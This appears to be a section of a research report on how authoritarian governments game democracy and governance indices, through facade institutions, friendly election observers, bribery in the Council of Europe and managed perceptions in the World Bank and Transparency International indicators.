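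The more recent figures fit the facade explanation better. V-Dem's count of closed autocracies rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. Some of the new ones, such as Burkina Faso, result from military coups, which have other causes. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) reports that in 2025 the American government cancelled most of its foreign aid programmes and did not condemn fraudulent elections. These changes came too late to explain most of the rise. If autocracies were holding elections because of foreign pressure, many more should stop holding them over the next few years.

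### Work for the ruler

The rival explanation is that these institutions help autocrats stay in power whether or not outsiders are watching. Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski argue that a dictator can buy off an individual with cash or a job, but a group that wants different policies is harder to satisfy. He needs a place to negotiate with its leaders out of public view, where their demands won't look like rebellion. A legislature works because he decides who gets in. King Hussein of Jordan gave the Muslim Brotherhood influence over education and social policy in return for its cooperation.

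To test this, Gandhi and Przeworski coded every dictatorship from 1946 to 1996 as having no parties, a single party, or several parties in the legislature. The data cover 3,518 country-years in 139 countries. They then predicted which arrangement each ruler should have had, given how much he needed people's cooperation and how strong his opponents probably were. The predictors included mineral exports, the type of ruler, the parties he inherited and the share of other countries that were democracies. The predictions were right for 63 percent of country-years, compared with 37 percent for always guessing the most common arrangement, so dictators evidently don't choose their institutions at random.

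The second step was to compare how long rulers lasted. The table gives average years in power for rulers whose tenure had ended, with the number of rulers in brackets.

| Arrangement the model predicted | Actually had no parties | Actually had one party | Actually had several |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parties | 6.3 (47) | 10.1 (59) | 10.1 (16) |
| One party | 3.6 (57) | 9.1 (32) | 8.8 (91) |
| Several parties | 1.9 (22) | too few cases | 5.3 (29) |

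Rulers with at least as many parties as the model predicted stayed in power for an average of 8.38 years, compared with 3.30 years for those with fewer. In every comparison, rulers who had parties outlasted those who had none.

The gap is large, but some of it probably arises because short tenures keep rulers from building institutions. A general whose colleagues overthrow him after a year hardly has time to found a party or convene a parliament. Gandhi and Przeworski call their measures of need and threat uncertain.

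*Autocratic Elections* (Knutsen, Nygård and Wig, 2017) deals with some of these problems by studying elections directly. It covers 259 regimes in 115 countries from 1946 to 2008. About 10 percent of the years in the data had an election for the chief executive, but 35 percent of the 199 regime breakdowns came in those years.

Their model lets an election have a short-lived effect and a lasting one. If t is the number of years since the last executive election, the election changes the log-odds of breakdown by:

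2.108 × 2^(−t) − 0.931 × 2^(−t/8)

The first term is the danger, which halves every year. The second is the benefit to the regime, which halves every eight years. Converting the result into odds, relative to a regime with no election behind it, gives:

| Years since the election | Odds of breakdown (no election = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.7 |

On these estimates, holding an election makes a regime less safe for a little over a year, and safer after that, than if it had held none. The estimated risk in an election year is five times the risk five years later. The danger remained when the researchers used the spread of elections in other countries to isolate elections that a regime had not simply timed to suit itself. The lasting benefit was much less robust, and in a simpler version of the model it was too small to distinguish from zero.

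Mexico and Guatemala both held elections in 1982. Mexico's ruling party, which always won, took 74 percent of the vote and stayed in power for years. In Guatemala the government's candidate also won, but accusations of fraud set off protests, and within weeks army officers staged a coup. The coup might have happened anyway, since the choice of candidate had already divided the army.

An election also gives the ruler information he otherwise lacks because of censorship. The results show where his opponents live, so he can direct favours or police to those places. Research cited by Knutsen and colleagues found that ruling parties often respond to a bad result by spending more on education and welfare, so voters can benefit even from an election the opposition had no chance of winning.

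The Loop's *Political institutions in authoritarian regimes may look democratic* reports that legislatures pass 95 percent of bills in authoritarian regimes, against 76 percent in democracies. The figure alone doesn't show whether members approve whatever they receive or the ruler bargains first and submits only what they will accept. Brazil's military rulers were surprised in 1967–68 when both of the parties they had set up rejected a tax bill and refused to lift the immunity of a member who had insulted the army.

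The two explanations are fairly compatible, since foreign pressure accounts well for when multiparty elections spread and co-optation for why dictators had parliaments decades earlier. Boix and Svolik (2009) offer a reason why the same parliament can matter in one decade and be a formality in the next. Institutions help a ruler share power with his allies only while the allies could plausibly overthrow him, and once he no longer fears them he stops sharing power. Even institutions that work this way were built to keep the ruler in office, so their effectiveness does not justify a higher democracy score.

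### Courts that did more than their founders wanted

Egypt's government created its constitutional court mainly to reassure investors. State-led development had faltered and the government needed private money, but owners had little reason to trust a regime that could seize their property. Moustafa (2003), in *Law versus the State*, argues that an independent court made the promise to respect property believable. The court served this purpose only because its judges really were independent, and opposition parties and human rights groups soon brought them other kinds of cases.

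According to MERIP, a publisher of research on the Middle East, the court struck down the country's election laws in 1986 and 1990, and in 2000 it required judges to supervise elections in full. Courts can rule only on the cases people bring, so the lawyers and citizens who sued deserve much of the credit. The government later reversed some of these gains, and a constitutional amendment in 2007 ended full judicial supervision.

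Elsewhere courts have served rulers more directly. In Nicaragua in 2009, a Supreme Court packed with Daniel Ortega's supporters overturned the constitutional ban on his re-election. In Honduras, Juan Orlando Hernández packed the court while he led the legislature, and after he became president it declared a similar ban inapplicable. Without these rulings, both men would have had to break the law openly. Ginsburg and Moustafa argue in *Rule by Law* that courts in authoritarian states deserve study because they matter to political life, and the Central American rulings support that as much as the Egyptian ones do. An index that recorded only whether a country had a constitutional court would give Egypt in 2000 and Nicaragua in 2009 the same score.

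### Women's seats and women's rights

Hyde also suggests that governments are signalling to an audience when they adopt quotas for women in their legislatures, as dozens of countries have done, including electoral autocracies. Quotas suit this purpose because the women in a legislature are easy to count, and because a ruler who controls nominations gives up little by changing who fills the seats.

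Rwanda has reserved 30 percent of the seats in its lower house for women since 2003, and women have held more than half of them since 2008. These women have real careers and some access to ministers. But the same party has governed since 1994, and if Rwanda's parliament resembles those of other autocracies, women's power in it has grown less than their share of seats.

Changes to women's legal rights can make a bigger difference to daily life. Côte d'Ivoire, which Levitsky and Way classed as competitive authoritarian in 2019, is the clearest case of a government reforming to improve its score from an outside body. According to MCC, the country adopted its new family code, which gives women equal rights to passports and jobs, in response to the scorecard.

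Saudi Arabia, a closed autocracy, began letting women drive in June 2018, probably in part to improve its image abroad. Few women held a Saudi licence when the ban ended, so most could not drive right away. In the weeks before, the authorities had arrested several women who had campaigned for the change.

These cases suggest that an autocracy can safely grant rights that women exercise one at a time, such as driving or holding a passport, but will be more careful about rights that let them organise. Three countries are too few to prove the pattern. If it holds, a high score for women's legal rights may be accurate and still mislead readers who take it as a sign of political opening. V-Dem scores liberal democracy separately and places Saudi Arabia among the lowest-scoring countries in the world for 2025.

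### Recording institutions and judging them

Applying a formal and a substantive measure to the same country shows clearly how they differ. Gandhi and Przeworski's coding of parties is a formal measure. A dictatorship gets the top value, 2, if two or more parties sit in the legislature, and a party counts as autonomous if it runs on its own list. Gandhi and Przeworski built the scale to study dictators and never offered it as a measure of democracy, but it works the way a naive index would.

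Under that rule, Russia would have scored 2 in the mid-1990s, when communists and nationalists sat in parliament and fought the president. It would still score 2 today, because several parties run separately and win seats, although none of them seriously challenges Putin.

Levitsky and Way, who judge how political competition works, classified Russia as competitive authoritarian in the early 1990s and as fully authoritarian by 2019. V-Dem labels it an electoral autocracy for 2025. V-Dem's experts rate factors such as media censorship and the fairness of elections, as well as whether elections take place. Russia's multiparty parliament keeps it out of V-Dem's closed autocracy category but doesn't make it a democracy.

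Even that small gain isn't guaranteed. Belarus still holds presidential and parliamentary elections, but V-Dem classes it as a closed autocracy. Facades mislead only measures that record whether an institution exists and nothing more, and the main democracy indices don't work that way.

Judging how institutions work in practice leads to disagreement. Levitsky and Way listed Kenya and Botswana as competitive authoritarian in 2019, while V-Dem counts both as democracies for 2025, though Kenya only narrowly. Some of the difference may reflect real change over six years, but some must come from the scholars' different standards for democracy. Deciding whether an election was fair enough takes more judgement than checking whether a parliament exists, so a government that dislikes the answer can always dispute it.

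### Facades that removed their rulers

Gambian voters defeated Yahya Jammeh in 2016, after he had ruled for 22 years. He conceded, changed his mind, and left only when neighbouring states sent troops. In Malaysia in 2018, the coalition that had governed since independence lost a national election for the first time. Both elections took place under rules that favoured the incumbent. If such elections can remove a ruler, perhaps the compilers should have rated them higher from the start.

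The record of the 35 regimes gives mixed support to the case for elections as a route to democracy, which weakened in the decade after the book that first studied them appeared. *Between Authoritarianism and Democracy*, a review of that book, noted that more than a third of the regimes had democratised between 1990 and 2008 while only one had regressed. By 2019, 21 had democratised at some point, but six of those had slid back. Because all 35 had competitive elections, the data can't show how many would have democratised without them.

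Levitsky and Way, in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, explain the regimes' different outcomes mainly by their countries' ties to the West and the strength of the ruling party and the state. By 2004, nearly all the regimes they had counted in the Americas and East-Central Europe, where those ties were closest, had become democracies. Institutional design mattered less, so an index compiler who looked only at the electoral law had little chance of predicting which elections would eventually bring down a government.

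Under this report's definition of gaming, a score is misleading if it is too high for the conditions of its own year. Malaysia's change of government in 2018 does not make its elections in the 1990s fairer, and Egypt's court rulings do not mean that the court's founders were liberals. A compiler should raise the score when a ruler loses an election and leaves office, or when a court rules against the government and the government obeys. Raising scores earlier, in the hope that institutions would begin to constrain the government, would also have raised the score of Cambodia, where the government banned the opposition instead.

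## Friendly election observers and bought international assessments

Freedom House's scores depend partly on what reputable election observers report, so a government that plans to rig an election has a reason to influence the observers as well as the count.

### Why rulers wanted friendlier observers

Rulers who refuse observers look guilty, which is one half of the dilemma Hyde described. Özkaraca and Pratt (2026) argue in *Blaming the Refs* that most governments therefore do better to let critical observers in and dispute their findings afterwards. Many hosts had also promised to admit observers when the members of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia and the other former Soviet states, gave one another a standing invitation to observe their elections in 1990.

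Admitting serious observers was also dangerous for governments. In Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004, observers from the OSCE's Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR) reported fraud, and mass protests overturned the results.

A ruler who could neither refuse election observers nor risk an honest verdict could still invite friendlier ones. The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a Russian-led group of former Soviet states, adopted its own framework for observing elections in 2002. That year a nominally independent organisation, CIS-EMO, started up in the Russian city of Nizhny Novgorod and began issuing reports almost identical to those of the CIS. *Mimicking Democracy Promotion*, an article in E-International Relations, quotes an OSCE interviewee who joked that if ODIHR's observers started wearing special hats, the CIS would wear them on its next mission.

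Low-quality or "zombie" election observers are international observers who are unwilling or unable to report honestly on flawed elections. They often come in small groups for election day alone, visit very few polling stations, and sometimes praise the vote before it has ended. Some are individuals with impressive titles. Experienced observers stayed away from Cambodia's 2018 election, from which the government had shut out the main opposition party. In their place, the government hosted members of right-wing populist parties from Europe, one of whom, from the UK Independence Party, said of the opposition, "I know nothing about it". The government presented their approval as that of "EU observers".

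### How common they are

Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024), in *Zombies Ahead*, tried to find every international group that observed any of 1,067 national elections held outside long-established rich democracies between 2000 and 2020. They found 141 groups and sorted them in two ways.

The first test was whether a group had signed the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, a voluntary code from 2005. The 107 groups that hadn't signed counted as low-quality. The second test was whether a group published its findings. A group failed if more than half of its final reports were missing or shorter than three pages. In total, 113 groups failed this test, including 14 that had signed the declaration. Reports by high-quality groups averaged 43 pages.

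Low-quality groups observed about 23 percent of elections in 2000 and 39 percent in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality observers stayed fairly flat, and by the end of the period the two kinds were present at about the same number of elections.

Neither test uses a group's verdicts, so a group doesn't count as low-quality merely for approving an election that the researchers disliked. The tests also produce some odd labels. *Supporting Information for “Zombies Ahead”*, which lists the groups, includes the United Nations human rights office among the low-quality ones because it hadn't signed the declaration. The growth probably doesn't depend on such cases, because the low-quality groups that observed most often were intergovernmental organisations such as the CIS, with 87 elections, and the Southern African Development Community (SADC), with 56.

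Bush and colleagues then estimated how likely an election was to have at least one low-quality group present. The probability was 42 percent for a country that exported nothing to Russia and 60 percent for one that sent a quarter of its exports there. It was also higher for members of authoritarian regional organisations, at 58 percent if a country's fellow members averaged 0.2 on V-Dem's electoral democracy scale, against 37 percent if they averaged 0.6. But this association was no longer statistically significant once the researchers also counted the organisations a country shared with Russia, so much of it may come from Russian-led bodies. Ties to China made no difference.

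A country's own level of democracy was a surprisingly weak predictor of whether it hosted low-quality observers, and countries in the middle of the scale were the most likely to host them. South Africa and Botswana, both democracies, have hosted SADC's observers because they are members. A friendly mission at an election is therefore poor evidence that the government intended to cheat. These findings are correlations, and the researchers say they can't separate Russian pressure from governments copying their partners. A country that had hosted low-quality observers before was about 40 percentage points more likely to host them again.

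### What a split verdict does

A favourable report that few people believe may still help a ruler if it makes people less sure of a critical one. Morrison, Savun and colleagues (2023), in *Competing Verdicts*, tested this on 328 internationally observed elections for national leaders, held between 1990 and 2012 in countries that weren't liberal democracies. They counted protests, clashes and similar events in the month after each vote.

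With two observer groups present and everything else average, the model predicts about 12 such events if both groups condemn the election, and about two if one condemns it and the other approves. Criticism multiplies the expected number of events by e^1.81, or about 6, and a split verdict multiplies that by e^−2.26, or about 0.10. The combined factor is 0.64, so on these estimates a contested condemnation leads to no more protest than no condemnation at all.

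The researchers controlled for the quality of the election and for earlier unrest, and the finding held when they compared elections within the same country. But it rests on few cases, because outright disagreement occurred in 9 percent of the elections with several observer groups, or at most about 30 elections. Governments that can attract friendly observers may also be better at preventing protest in ways the controls don't capture.

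To get round that problem, they ran a survey experiment in Turkey in December 2022. The 583 respondents read about an imaginary close election observed by the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States. Those who read that the two bodies disagreed were more likely to think the election fair, and less likely to support protests, than those who read that both had condemned it. When the bodies disagreed, the researchers chose at random which one approved, so the OSCE praised the vote in half of those cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence about disagreement but doesn't isolate the effect of a zombie observer. Only 14 percent of respondents supported the governing party, so it mostly measures the opposition's reaction.

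Özkaraca and Pratt isolated the effect of a low-quality observer's approval and got a different result. About 1,000 Kenyans read about a disputed future election, and a critical report from the African Union or the European Union lowered their rating of its integrity by about two points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some then read that the government had replied by citing approval from the East African Community, a low-quality observer. This reply had no effect on average, but strong supporters of the winner became more confident in the election and opponents became less confident.

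They ran a similar test on 205 current and former American foreign policy officials in a simulated meeting about the same election. The critical report lowered the officials' confidence by 25 points out of 100, and the friendly verdict restored perhaps a third of that, though this recovery could be chance (p = 0.09). When the government attacked the critical observers instead, confidence recovered about as much, but the officials became less willing to continue aid. Citing a friendly observer did not have this effect.

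The results may differ because friendly verdicts work best on people who know little about the country and don't take sides in its politics. Neither study tested the expert coders who supply ratings for democracy indices. These coders should know the observer groups better than most officials do, so a CIS endorsement probably has little influence on them, much less than praise from a body they respect would.

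### Azerbaijan, October 2013

President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan won a third term on 9 October 2013 with 85 percent of the vote, and officials credited his closest rival, Jamil Hasanli, with 5.5 percent, Christopher Walker and Alexander Cooley reported in Foreign Policy. The election commission counted nearly 1,300 international observers from 50 organisations. *Disgraced*, a report by the European Stability Initiative, a Berlin think tank, found that 49 of the organisations praised the election and only ODIHR did not.

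| Mission | Presence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ODIHR | 13 experts from 28 August, then 30 long-term observers, 319 people in all by election day | "Significant problems" at all stages of election day |
| OSCE Parliamentary Assembly | 26 parliamentarians and staff, alongside ODIHR | Joined ODIHR's critical statement, but its leader praised the seven polling stations she visited |
| Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) | Delegation in Baku from 7 to 10 October | "Free, fair and transparent" |
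| European Parliament | Seven observers | Joint statement with PACE |

The think tank's tally is a little unfair to the OSCE parliamentarians, whose delegation joined in the criticism. The evidence for that criticism is in OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Azerbaijan Presidential Election 9 October 2013* (2013). The joint team rated voting negatively at 12 percent of the 1,163 polling stations where it observed and saw signs of ballot-box stuffing at 39 stations. Vote counting was far worse, and the team rated 58 percent of the 105 counts it watched bad or very bad. At 15 of those counts, officials had signed the results form before results were available.

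These figures suggest how a brief visitor could honestly have been impressed. Someone who visited seven randomly chosen stations and skipped the count had a 41 percent chance (0.88 to the seventh power) of seeing no station that ODIHR's team would have rated negatively. That could excuse a favorable remark about those seven stations, but not a claim that the whole election was free and fair, because the authorities had jailed a would-be candidate, Ilgar Mammadov, in February and the president had received 92 percent of television coverage during the campaign.

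The government used the praise immediately. PACE and the European Parliament's delegation held their press conference in a Baku hotel less than two hours before ODIHR's in the same building, and state-friendly media reported it promptly. Pro-government journalists then disrupted ODIHR's event so badly that its mission head, Tana de Zulueta, had to leave the room, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR). Azerbaijan's Central Election Commission rejected ODIHR's findings as an insult to the voters. Two weeks later Pino Arlacchi, who had led the European Parliament's observers, told an Azerbaijani news agency that ODIHR's experts were easy to manipulate because nobody had elected them.

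The European Parliament had not planned to send Arlacchi's delegation. In his own report, *Election Observation Delegation to the Presidential Elections in Azerbaijan*, he records that the body that sets the Parliament's observation priorities had left this election off its list in July.

None of this moved Azerbaijan's democracy rating much, and Freedom House continued to class the country as Not Free. The campaign failed by that measure, but the choice of observers still matters because Bush and colleagues' supplement lists PACE and the European Parliament among the high-quality observers. An analyst looking for a reputable opinion could have cited either.

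### Buying influence in the Council of Europe

Azerbaijan joined the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, in 2001. The Council's assembly, PACE, consists of members of national parliaments and can criticise a member state, suspend its delegation's rights and observe its elections.

After Azerbaijan's flawed 2005 parliamentary election, the Swiss PACE member Andreas Gross and others challenged the credentials of the country's new delegation. PACE rejected sanctions by 100 votes to 67 in January 2006, according to Panorama.am's *Total electoral fraud in Azerbaijan reveals broken system of international election observation* (2015), which draws on an essay by Gerald Knaus, head of the European Stability Initiative. The British Conservative Robert Walter, who opposed sanctions, led PACE's observers in 2013. Voting against sanctions isn't evidence of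 bribery, and some members sincerely thought punishment would achieve nothing.

Knaus's think tank made the bribery allegation in 2012 in *Caviar Diplomacy*, which drew on interviews with anonymous Azerbaijani sources from the year before. It described gifts of caviar, carpets and money to friendly members of the assembly. The assembly did little about the allegation, and in January 2013 it voted down a report on Azerbaijan's political prisoners by 125 votes to 79.

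Prosecutors in Milan found firmer evidence, tracing more than €2 million from Azerbaijan to Luca Volontè, an Italian who had led the centre-right group in the assembly when it rejected the report on prisoners. He said the money was consultancy fees. In 2017 journalists published bank records showing how Azerbaijani money had reached European politicians through British shell companies.

The assembly then appointed three former judges to investigate. In April 2018 they reported strong suspicions that several current and former members had acted corruptly in Azerbaijan's favour. They couldn't compel witnesses or search bank accounts, so their findings did not prove a crime. The assembly barred more than a dozen former members from its premises for life.

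In January 2021 a Milan court sentenced Volontè to four years in prison for taking bribes, a first-instance verdict that he could appeal. In July 2025 a Munich court gave Eduard Lintner, a former German member of the assembly, a nine-month suspended sentence for bribing a fellow German member to act in Azerbaijan's interest.

The evidence that Azerbaijan paid for influence in the assembly is unusually strong for this subject, where most claims of gaming are inferred from scores. The evidence that it paid for the observers' verdict on the 2013 election is weaker. Volontè's case centred on the assembly's own politics, above all the vote on political prisoners nine months before the election, and doesn't show that anybody paid for the verdict.

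In January 2024 the assembly voted 76 to 10 to reject the credentials of Azerbaijan's delegation, partly because Azerbaijan hadn't invited the assembly to observe its presidential election in February.

### Belarus and Tanzania in 2025

Belarus effectively refused ODIHR observers for the presidential election of January 2025 by inviting them less than two weeks beforehand. ODIHR's core team normally arrives six to eight weeks ahead, and the office said it was too late for meaningful observation. Missions from the CIS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc led by China and Russia, did attend, and both endorsed the vote. Officially, Alexander Lukashenko won almost 87 percent. The endorsements did little to persuade Western governments or V-Dem, which classes Belarus as a closed autocracy for 2025.

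Friendly observers sometimes criticize the elections they observe. In October 2025 Tanzania's president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, won about 98 percent of the vote after the authorities kept her main rivals off the ballot. SADC's mission concluded that voters in most areas could not express their democratic will. Bush and colleagues code SADC as a low-quality observer and describe it as unable or unwilling to report fraud. An index compiler who ignored every group they code as low-quality would have missed a useful warning.

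### Are the established missions any better?

Governments that receive bad reports reply that the established missions are political too. Russia and several of its neighbours have accused ODIHR of double standards since the early 2000s, including in a joint declaration, the Astana Appeal.

Mochtak, Drnovsky and Lesschaeve (2022), in *Bias in the eye of beholder*, checked the accusation against 303 OSCE reports from 1995 to 2020. They used a program that scores each report by how closely its wording resembles that of very favourable or very harsh reports, then compared the scores with V-Dem's expert ratings of the same elections. The scores matched the ratings well, and more closely over time. But the countries behind the Astana Appeal received more favourable reports than the ratings would predict. Mochtak and colleagues suggest that years of Russian pressure had made the OSCE cautious.

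This is decent evidence against the Russian complaint, but weaker evidence of leniency towards Russia. The gap was zero in the simplest comparison and appeared only with controls for factors such as national income and the type of election. V-Dem's experts may also have read the OSCE's reports, which would make the agreement look stronger than it is.

Observers seem to have other biases too. Richer countries and those with more natural resources got gentler OSCE reports than the experts' ratings implied, a bias that would have favoured Azerbaijan. Morrison and colleagues cite research showing that Western observers tend to overlook malpractice when the opposition is Islamist or there is a risk of civil war. Observers can also be too harsh. In 2019 the Organization of American States alleged serious irregularities in Bolivia's count, and President Evo Morales lost office soon afterwards. Later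 analyses questioned the statistics behind the claim.

Outsiders could check the Bolivian claim because the organisation had published its reasoning. They can't check a group that publishes nothing in the same way, so counting known mistakes will tend to make the worst observers look better than they are. The biases in the OSCE's reports are also shifts in tone, much smaller than the gap between ODIHR's and PACE's assessments in Baku in 2013.

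Mochtak and colleagues also found that larger missions, relative to the size of the country, wrote harsher reports, probably because more observers see more. A host therefore has some control over even an honest mission if it can limit the mission's size. In 2021 Russia capped the OSCE at 60 observers for its parliamentary election, and the OSCE decided not to send any.

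## Indicators built from perceptions, and governments that manage perceptions

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators and the Corruption Perceptions Index consist almost entirely of the opinions of country experts and business managers, and the World Bank also includes those of ordinary citizens. A government therefore can't raise its score just by passing a law. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, conclude that data of this kind are "not susceptible" to gaming. In a paper with the same title, Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), from the team that took over the project, claim only that perceptions are harder to game. The weaker claim is safer, because a government can influence perceptions of a country without governing it differently.

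### How many opinions become one score

World Bank staff build the Worldwide Governance Indicators from data that others collect. Since the method last changed, in December 2025, they have used more than 400 indicators from 35 sources. Fourteen of the sources survey households or firms, and the other 21 rely on experts. The staff first convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, so that a 2 on a four-point scale becomes (2 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.33. They then average all of a source's answers on the same subject, so that a source with twenty questions counts no more than a source with two.

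Sources use their scales differently. One may hand out marks between 6 and 10 while another uses the full range from 0 to 10. The Bank's model therefore treats each source's mark as the country's true quality plus an error, stretched and shifted by that source's marking habits. It removes the habits and gives each source this weight:

w = (1/σ²) / (1 + the sum of 1/σ² over all sources)

Here σ² is the variance of the source's error. Nobody can observe the error directly, so the model estimates its variance from how closely the source agrees with the others. A source that agrees closely gets a small estimated variance and a large weight.

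Suppose three sources rate an invented country, with error variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their values of 1/σ² are 2, 2 and 1. Dividing each by 6, which is their sum plus 1, gives weights of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. If the sources put the country at 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, on a scale where the world average is 0 and nearly all countries fall between −2.5 and 2.5, its score is 0.43. The weights add up to 5/6 rather than 1, which pulls the score towards the world average. The standard error is 1/√6, or 0.41, and the 90 percent margin of error is 1.64 times that, or 0.67, which gives a range from −0.24 to 1.10. Ten sources with error variances of 0.5 would cut the margin to 0.36.

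Transparency International uses a simpler method for its Corruption Perceptions Index. Its *Short Methodology Note* says that the 2025 index standardises scores from 13 sources, takes the plain average of those available for each country, and rounds it to a whole number. A country needs at least three sources to be included. The scores are standardised using the average and spread of the 2012 index, so readers can compare scores from 2012 onwards but not with earlier ones, as *The ABCs of the CPI* explains.

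Both indices contain old opinions. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* lists an African Development Bank assessment from 2023 among its sources, and the World Bank carries a source's last value forward until a new one appears. Real improvements and publicity campaigns can therefore take years to affect scores fully.

The World Bank's 2025 revision also stopped resetting the world average to zero each year, a practice that had weakened Pritchett's evidence that most states were not becoming more capable. The scores, recalculated back to 1996, show a statistically significant worldwide rise in government effectiveness, which lasted until about 2016. This is in tension with his finding of stagnation, though changes in the mix of sources can also move the average. The new scores run from 0, for a hypothetical country with the worst possible mark from every global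 source, to 100, for one with the best.

The Bank also dropped sources produced by a single national government, such as the US State Department's report on human trafficking, which closes one route for political influence. It removed 27 political indicators that it judged too vague, too weakly linked to economic development or largely outside a government's control, including indicators on the rights to associate and to assemble peacefully. Jiang and colleagues report that scores with and without these indicators correlate at 0.99. The overall order of countries therefore barely changed, but the correlation doesn't show how much less a particular government's score would now fall if it banned protests.

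### When a difference in rank means nothing

In the 2024 update, Zambia scored higher than Guatemala for government effectiveness, but their 90 percent ranges overlapped. Kaufmann and Kraay's rule of thumb is that such a difference is not statistically significant, so Zambia's better rank is no evidence that its government works better. Mauritius scored far above both, and its range overlapped with neither.

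Treating two countries as different only when their ranges don't overlap is a strict rule. If their errors are independent and equally large, the ranges separate only when the gap between the scores reaches 3.28 standard errors, whereas an ordinary test at the same 90 percent level requires 2.32. Overlapping ranges therefore don't prove that two countries are alike. Even under the strict rule, more than 60 percent of country pairs differed significantly in 2024. The remaining pairs are mostly close neighbours in the ranking, and these are the countries a minister is most likely to boast about overtaking.

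Changes over time are much harder to detect. Only 0.2 percent of one-year changes and 7 percent of ten-year changes were significant. When a government celebrates its rise since last year, that rise is nearly always noise, and a government that did reduce corruption last year will probably not see a significant improvement in its score.

Kurtz and Schrank, in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, a conference draft, note that Italy's rule-of-law score fell from 0.97 in 1996 to 0.37 in 2006, just below Tunisia's 0.38. The gap with Tunisia is well within Italy's margin of error of about 0.23, based on a standard error of 0.14. The fall of 0.60 is too large to dismiss as measurement error unless the standard error in 1996 was above roughly 0.23. Kurtz and Schrank suspect that some of the fall occurred because the compilers changed their definition of the rule of law from respect for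 rules in general to a later one about police, courts and contracts.

The compilers publish margins of error, but many users ignore them. Desbordes and Koop (2014), in *The Known Unknowns of Governance*, observe that existing research uses the scores and discards the standard errors. In the World Bank's *External Review of the Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2024), an outside panel complains that some credit rating agencies use countries' ranks, although an absolute measure may better indicate whether a government will repay its debts.

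### Do the raters agree because they are right?

The margins of error are calculated as if sources make their mistakes independently. If one rater copies another, the two provide only one independent assessment, and the published margin is too narrow. The weighting makes this worse, since a model that gives more weight to sources that agree would give both raters more weight.

Kaufmann and Kraay tested whether commercial risk-rating firms copy one another by comparing four of them with two surveys of business executives. Executives are less likely than rating firms to copy a firm's ratings. If copying were common, the firms should agree with one another more than with the surveys, and their agreement should grow as they correct past differences. From 2005 onwards, the firms agreed with the surveys about as much as with one another on five of the six indicators, and their agreement with one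 another did not grow.

They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. The test would detect raters who copy each other's marks, but not an error that rating firms and executives share because they read the same newspapers and attend the same investment conferences. A government with a good publicity department would want to create that kind of error.

At least eight of the 13 sources behind the 2025 Corruption Perceptions Index come from organisations that also supply the Worldwide Governance Indicators, including the EIU, Freedom House and the World Bank itself. A country's improvement on both is therefore much weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

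Kurtz and Schrank object that the indicators give too much influence to business, especially foreign business. Squatters and landlords would disagree about whether a government that evicts squatters is threatening property or protecting it. The rule-of-law indicator covers police, courts and contracts but almost entirely leaves out the inspectors who enforce labour, food and safety law. On their account, a government could presumably stop inspecting factories without losing points.

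Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006), in *Growth and Governance*, reply that if businesspeople had peculiar views, their ratings would not match other people's. Across 23 African countries, one survey of executives had a correlation of 0.7 with a survey of ordinary citizens, but only 0.43 with another survey of firms. This is a good defence of using the indicators to sort countries, but a weaker defence of using them to judge a single reform, because managers and workers can agree that Denmark is better run than Chad and still disagree about whether Denmark should abolish its labour inspectorate.

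Good economic news may also raise all of a country's scores, which researchers call the halo effect. Kurtz and Schrank found that countries whose economies had grown faster over the previous two years scored higher on government effectiveness, after controlling for income, education and population. Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the analysis for all six indicators in seven years and found a significant positive link in 32 of 42 cases. When they entered income as a logarithm and used a schooling measure that covered about 150 countries instead of 100, only six of the 42 links were still significantly positive, and seven were significantly negative.

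They also argue that competent government produces growth over decades, so recent growth may just reflect a long record of good government. When they added growth over the previous 20 years, recent growth mattered in only one of five periods. This argument is more convincing than their other one, in which they changed two things at once and so can't say which made the link disappear.

Finally, they reply that even on Kurtz and Schrank's own method, the halo explains only 1.6 to 5.6 percent of the variation between countries. If those figures are ratios of variances, they understate the effect on a single country. Their square roots imply that a country with growth one standard deviation above average would gain 0.13 to 0.24 of a standard deviation on its score, about the size of Italy's margin of error in 2006. A boom could move a country up several places, but not from the bottom of the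 table to the top.

Langbein and Knack (2008), in *The worldwide governance indicators and tautology*, question whether the six indicators measure six different things. Their statistical tests suggest that all six reflect the same broad opinion of how well a country is run, and they think the same is true of the Corruption Perceptions Index.

Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010), in *Response to “The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None”*, answer that the tests show only that the six scores are strongly correlated. University education and earnings are also correlated, either because education raises earnings or because clever people get more of both, yet nobody concludes that data on schooling are worthless. Their logic is right, but a reader who sees a country's corruption score rise still can't tell whether corruption fell or the country's general reputation improved. The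 2025 revision makes it slightly harder to distinguish the two, because one indicator can now count towards two of the six scores.

### Expert coders and the decline of democracy

Expert coders supply much of the data for democracy indices, which have recorded a worldwide decline since the early 2010s. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng tested whether the decline also appears in indicators that require little judgement. They looked at how well incumbents do in elections, how often incumbents lose power, whether leaders break term limits and how many journalists are killed, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade.

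Democracy scores may have fallen because coders have become gloomier, perhaps from repeatedly reading that democracy is in crisis. Their bias would have to grow over time to produce a decline, because a coder who is always too harsh lowers every year's score by the same amount and leaves the trend unchanged.

The other possibility is that rulers now damage democracy in ways that are hard to count. A president can jail an editor instead of having him killed, and win with 55 percent of the vote instead of 95. He can also get a friendly court to lift the term limit, as happened in Nicaragua and Honduras, instead of breaking it. If rulers do this because they know what outsiders count, they are gaming the objective measures, and the experts have noticed damage that those measures miss.

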